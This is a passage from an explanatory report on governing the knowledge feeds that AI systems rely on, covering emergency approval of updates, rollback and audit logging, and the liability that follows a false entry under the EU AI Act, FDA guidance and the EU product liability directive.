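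Two people should approve it, one who knows the subject, such as a senior pharmacist or security analyst, and one who is responsible for running the system. Both need deputies for nights and weekends. One of them should confirm the news outside the feed, for instance by calling the provider on a number already in the inventory, since an intruder could put a false number in the notice. Their approval should cover only the entries they name and expire after a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours, unless the ordinary review has finished.

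If the pharmacist doesn't answer at two in the morning, the system can still warn doctors that the provider has lowered the dose limit and that the hospital has not yet confirmed the change. The doctors can then check the dose before the software starts enforcing the new limit.

### Rolling back

A rollback returns the system to an earlier snapshot. The full procedure also has to deal with what the system did in the meantime:

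1. Stop the feed, and stop the system from acting on it.
2. Restore the last snapshot from before the bad entry arrived.
3. Rebuild the search index from that snapshot.
4. Clear the stored answers and anything agents saved to memory from the entry.
5. Find every output that used the entry.
6. Correct those outputs, starting with any that could injure someone.
7. Tell the people affected.
8. Inform the provider.

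Staff must stop the feed first, because the scheduled program might otherwise fetch the bad version again within minutes. They should keep a copy of that version as evidence and block its hash. They should not reset the record of the highest version number the system has accepted, since that would let an attacker replay old files. If the operator stored an index with the snapshot, restoring that index is quicker than rebuilding it, but the system must also use the embedding model that made it, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

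Steps 7 and 8 can begin as soon as staff confirm the error. Other customers may be loading the same entry, and a doctor should not have to wait for the index before hearing about a wrong dose.

Rolling back a bad update corrects future outputs but not the ones already given. To find those, staff need a log that records each output's time, recipient, snapshot and model version, and the identifiers of the passages or rules that the system used. Suppose a false dosing interval stays live for three days in a system that gives 5,000 answers a day, and the wrong answers remain in patients' records after the rollback. Staff might find 40 answers that drew on the entry, but without the log they would have to check all 15,000 or send a vague warning to everyone.

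A log lists only what the system used, so even a good one cannot directly identify answers that went wrong because an entry was missing. To find them, staff have to rerun that period's questions on the corrected snapshot and compare the answers. A missing vaccine reminder leaves no output, so a hospital would have to rerun the engine for every patient it saw during that period.

Staff have to correct the system's record and also contact anyone who has already acted on a wrong answer, to ask what they did with it. For example, a lawyer may have copied a wrong deadline into a letter, or a nurse may have booked a vaccination too early.

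### When a rollback does harm

Restoring a snapshot also removes every good update made since it was taken. Suppose the operator of a legal assistant discovered a false entry on 3 August 2026 and restored a snapshot from 20 July. The false entry would be gone, but the assistant would again give the old start date for the AI Act's high-risk rules. Restoring last week's version of a blocklist would unblock every malicious domain added since then and block again the websites whose owners had cleaned them up.

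If staff can use the log to trace the fault to a few entries, withdrawing only those is safer. A full rollback makes sense when nobody knows how far the damage extends, for example after someone steals a signing key. Staff can then check the later updates and add them back, beginning with safety warnings. If they have to switch off an alert in the meantime, they should tell the clinicians who rely on it.

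An older rule is sometimes the correct one, as it was after the court suspended the January vaccination schedule. Even then, restoring the whole feed from the previous May could discard unrelated corrections, so it is better to publish a new release containing the older schedule.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to maintain an incident response plan for their AI supply chain. An operator can test the plan by planting a harmless false entry in the sandbox and timing how long staff take to remove it and find every answer that used it.

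### Who is responsible

The Australian agency also recommends contracts that include security requirements and divide responsibility between the parties, and says suppliers should report incidents as soon as they discover them. For a knowledge feed, the contract should give the operator prompt notice of corrections and the right to keep old snapshots and warn others. Contractual obligations prevented Kodituwakku and colleagues from naming the 16 threat-intelligence providers they studied, and a similar clause could stop an operator from telling customers where a false entry came from. Users of free public feeds may have no one to negotiate these terms with.

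In the EU, some of these terms will become compulsory. Under the AI Act as amended in July 2026, the maker of a high-risk system (the "provider") and any company that supplies components or services for it must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. Breaches can lead to fines. Suppliers that offer components or services to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The rule does not mention knowledge feeds, but a commercial drug database built into a high-risk system would probably count as a component or service.

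These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes the administration of justice. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act's data quality criteria cover the datasets that makers use to train, validate and test a system, so they do not clearly extend to a feed that the system reads later. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. An operator should check that those logs identify feed entries, because a general event log may not help much in a rollback.

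The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new, non-binding guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, software is likely to avoid regulation as a medical device if it works from ordinary clinical information, presents options and explains its reasoning well enough for a clinician to assess it. Software that gives time-critical instructions is likely to face oversight. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical" and that the guidance covers only tools for health professionals. A software maker that plans to send emergency instructions through a feed should therefore check whether doing so would make its product a regulated device.

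An injured patient may be able to claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they were not at fault. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. The directive does not treat information as a product, so a patient could not use it to sue over the text of a guideline alone. But a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions can count as a component, and the directive's example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A stream of dosing rules for a vaccination engine looks similar, although courts have yet to decide such a case.

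If a feed counts as a component, the software's manufacturer is liable for defects the feed causes, provided the manufacturer supplies the feed or has agreed to its use. Making the connection technically possible does not count as agreement. The feed's provider can also be liable. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the fault arose after the sale, or reduce it by showing that a forger contributed to the harm. It can also be liable for failing to supply a software update needed for safety, so holding updates for too long carries a legal risk. A contract cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person, but whoever pays compensation can seek to recover money from others who are liable.

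The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A company that loses sales because a blocklist wrongly includes its website cannot claim under it, and neither can a client who loses only money after relying on a repealed rule. Both would have to rely on a contract or on national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive never became law, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps its withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were still divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.
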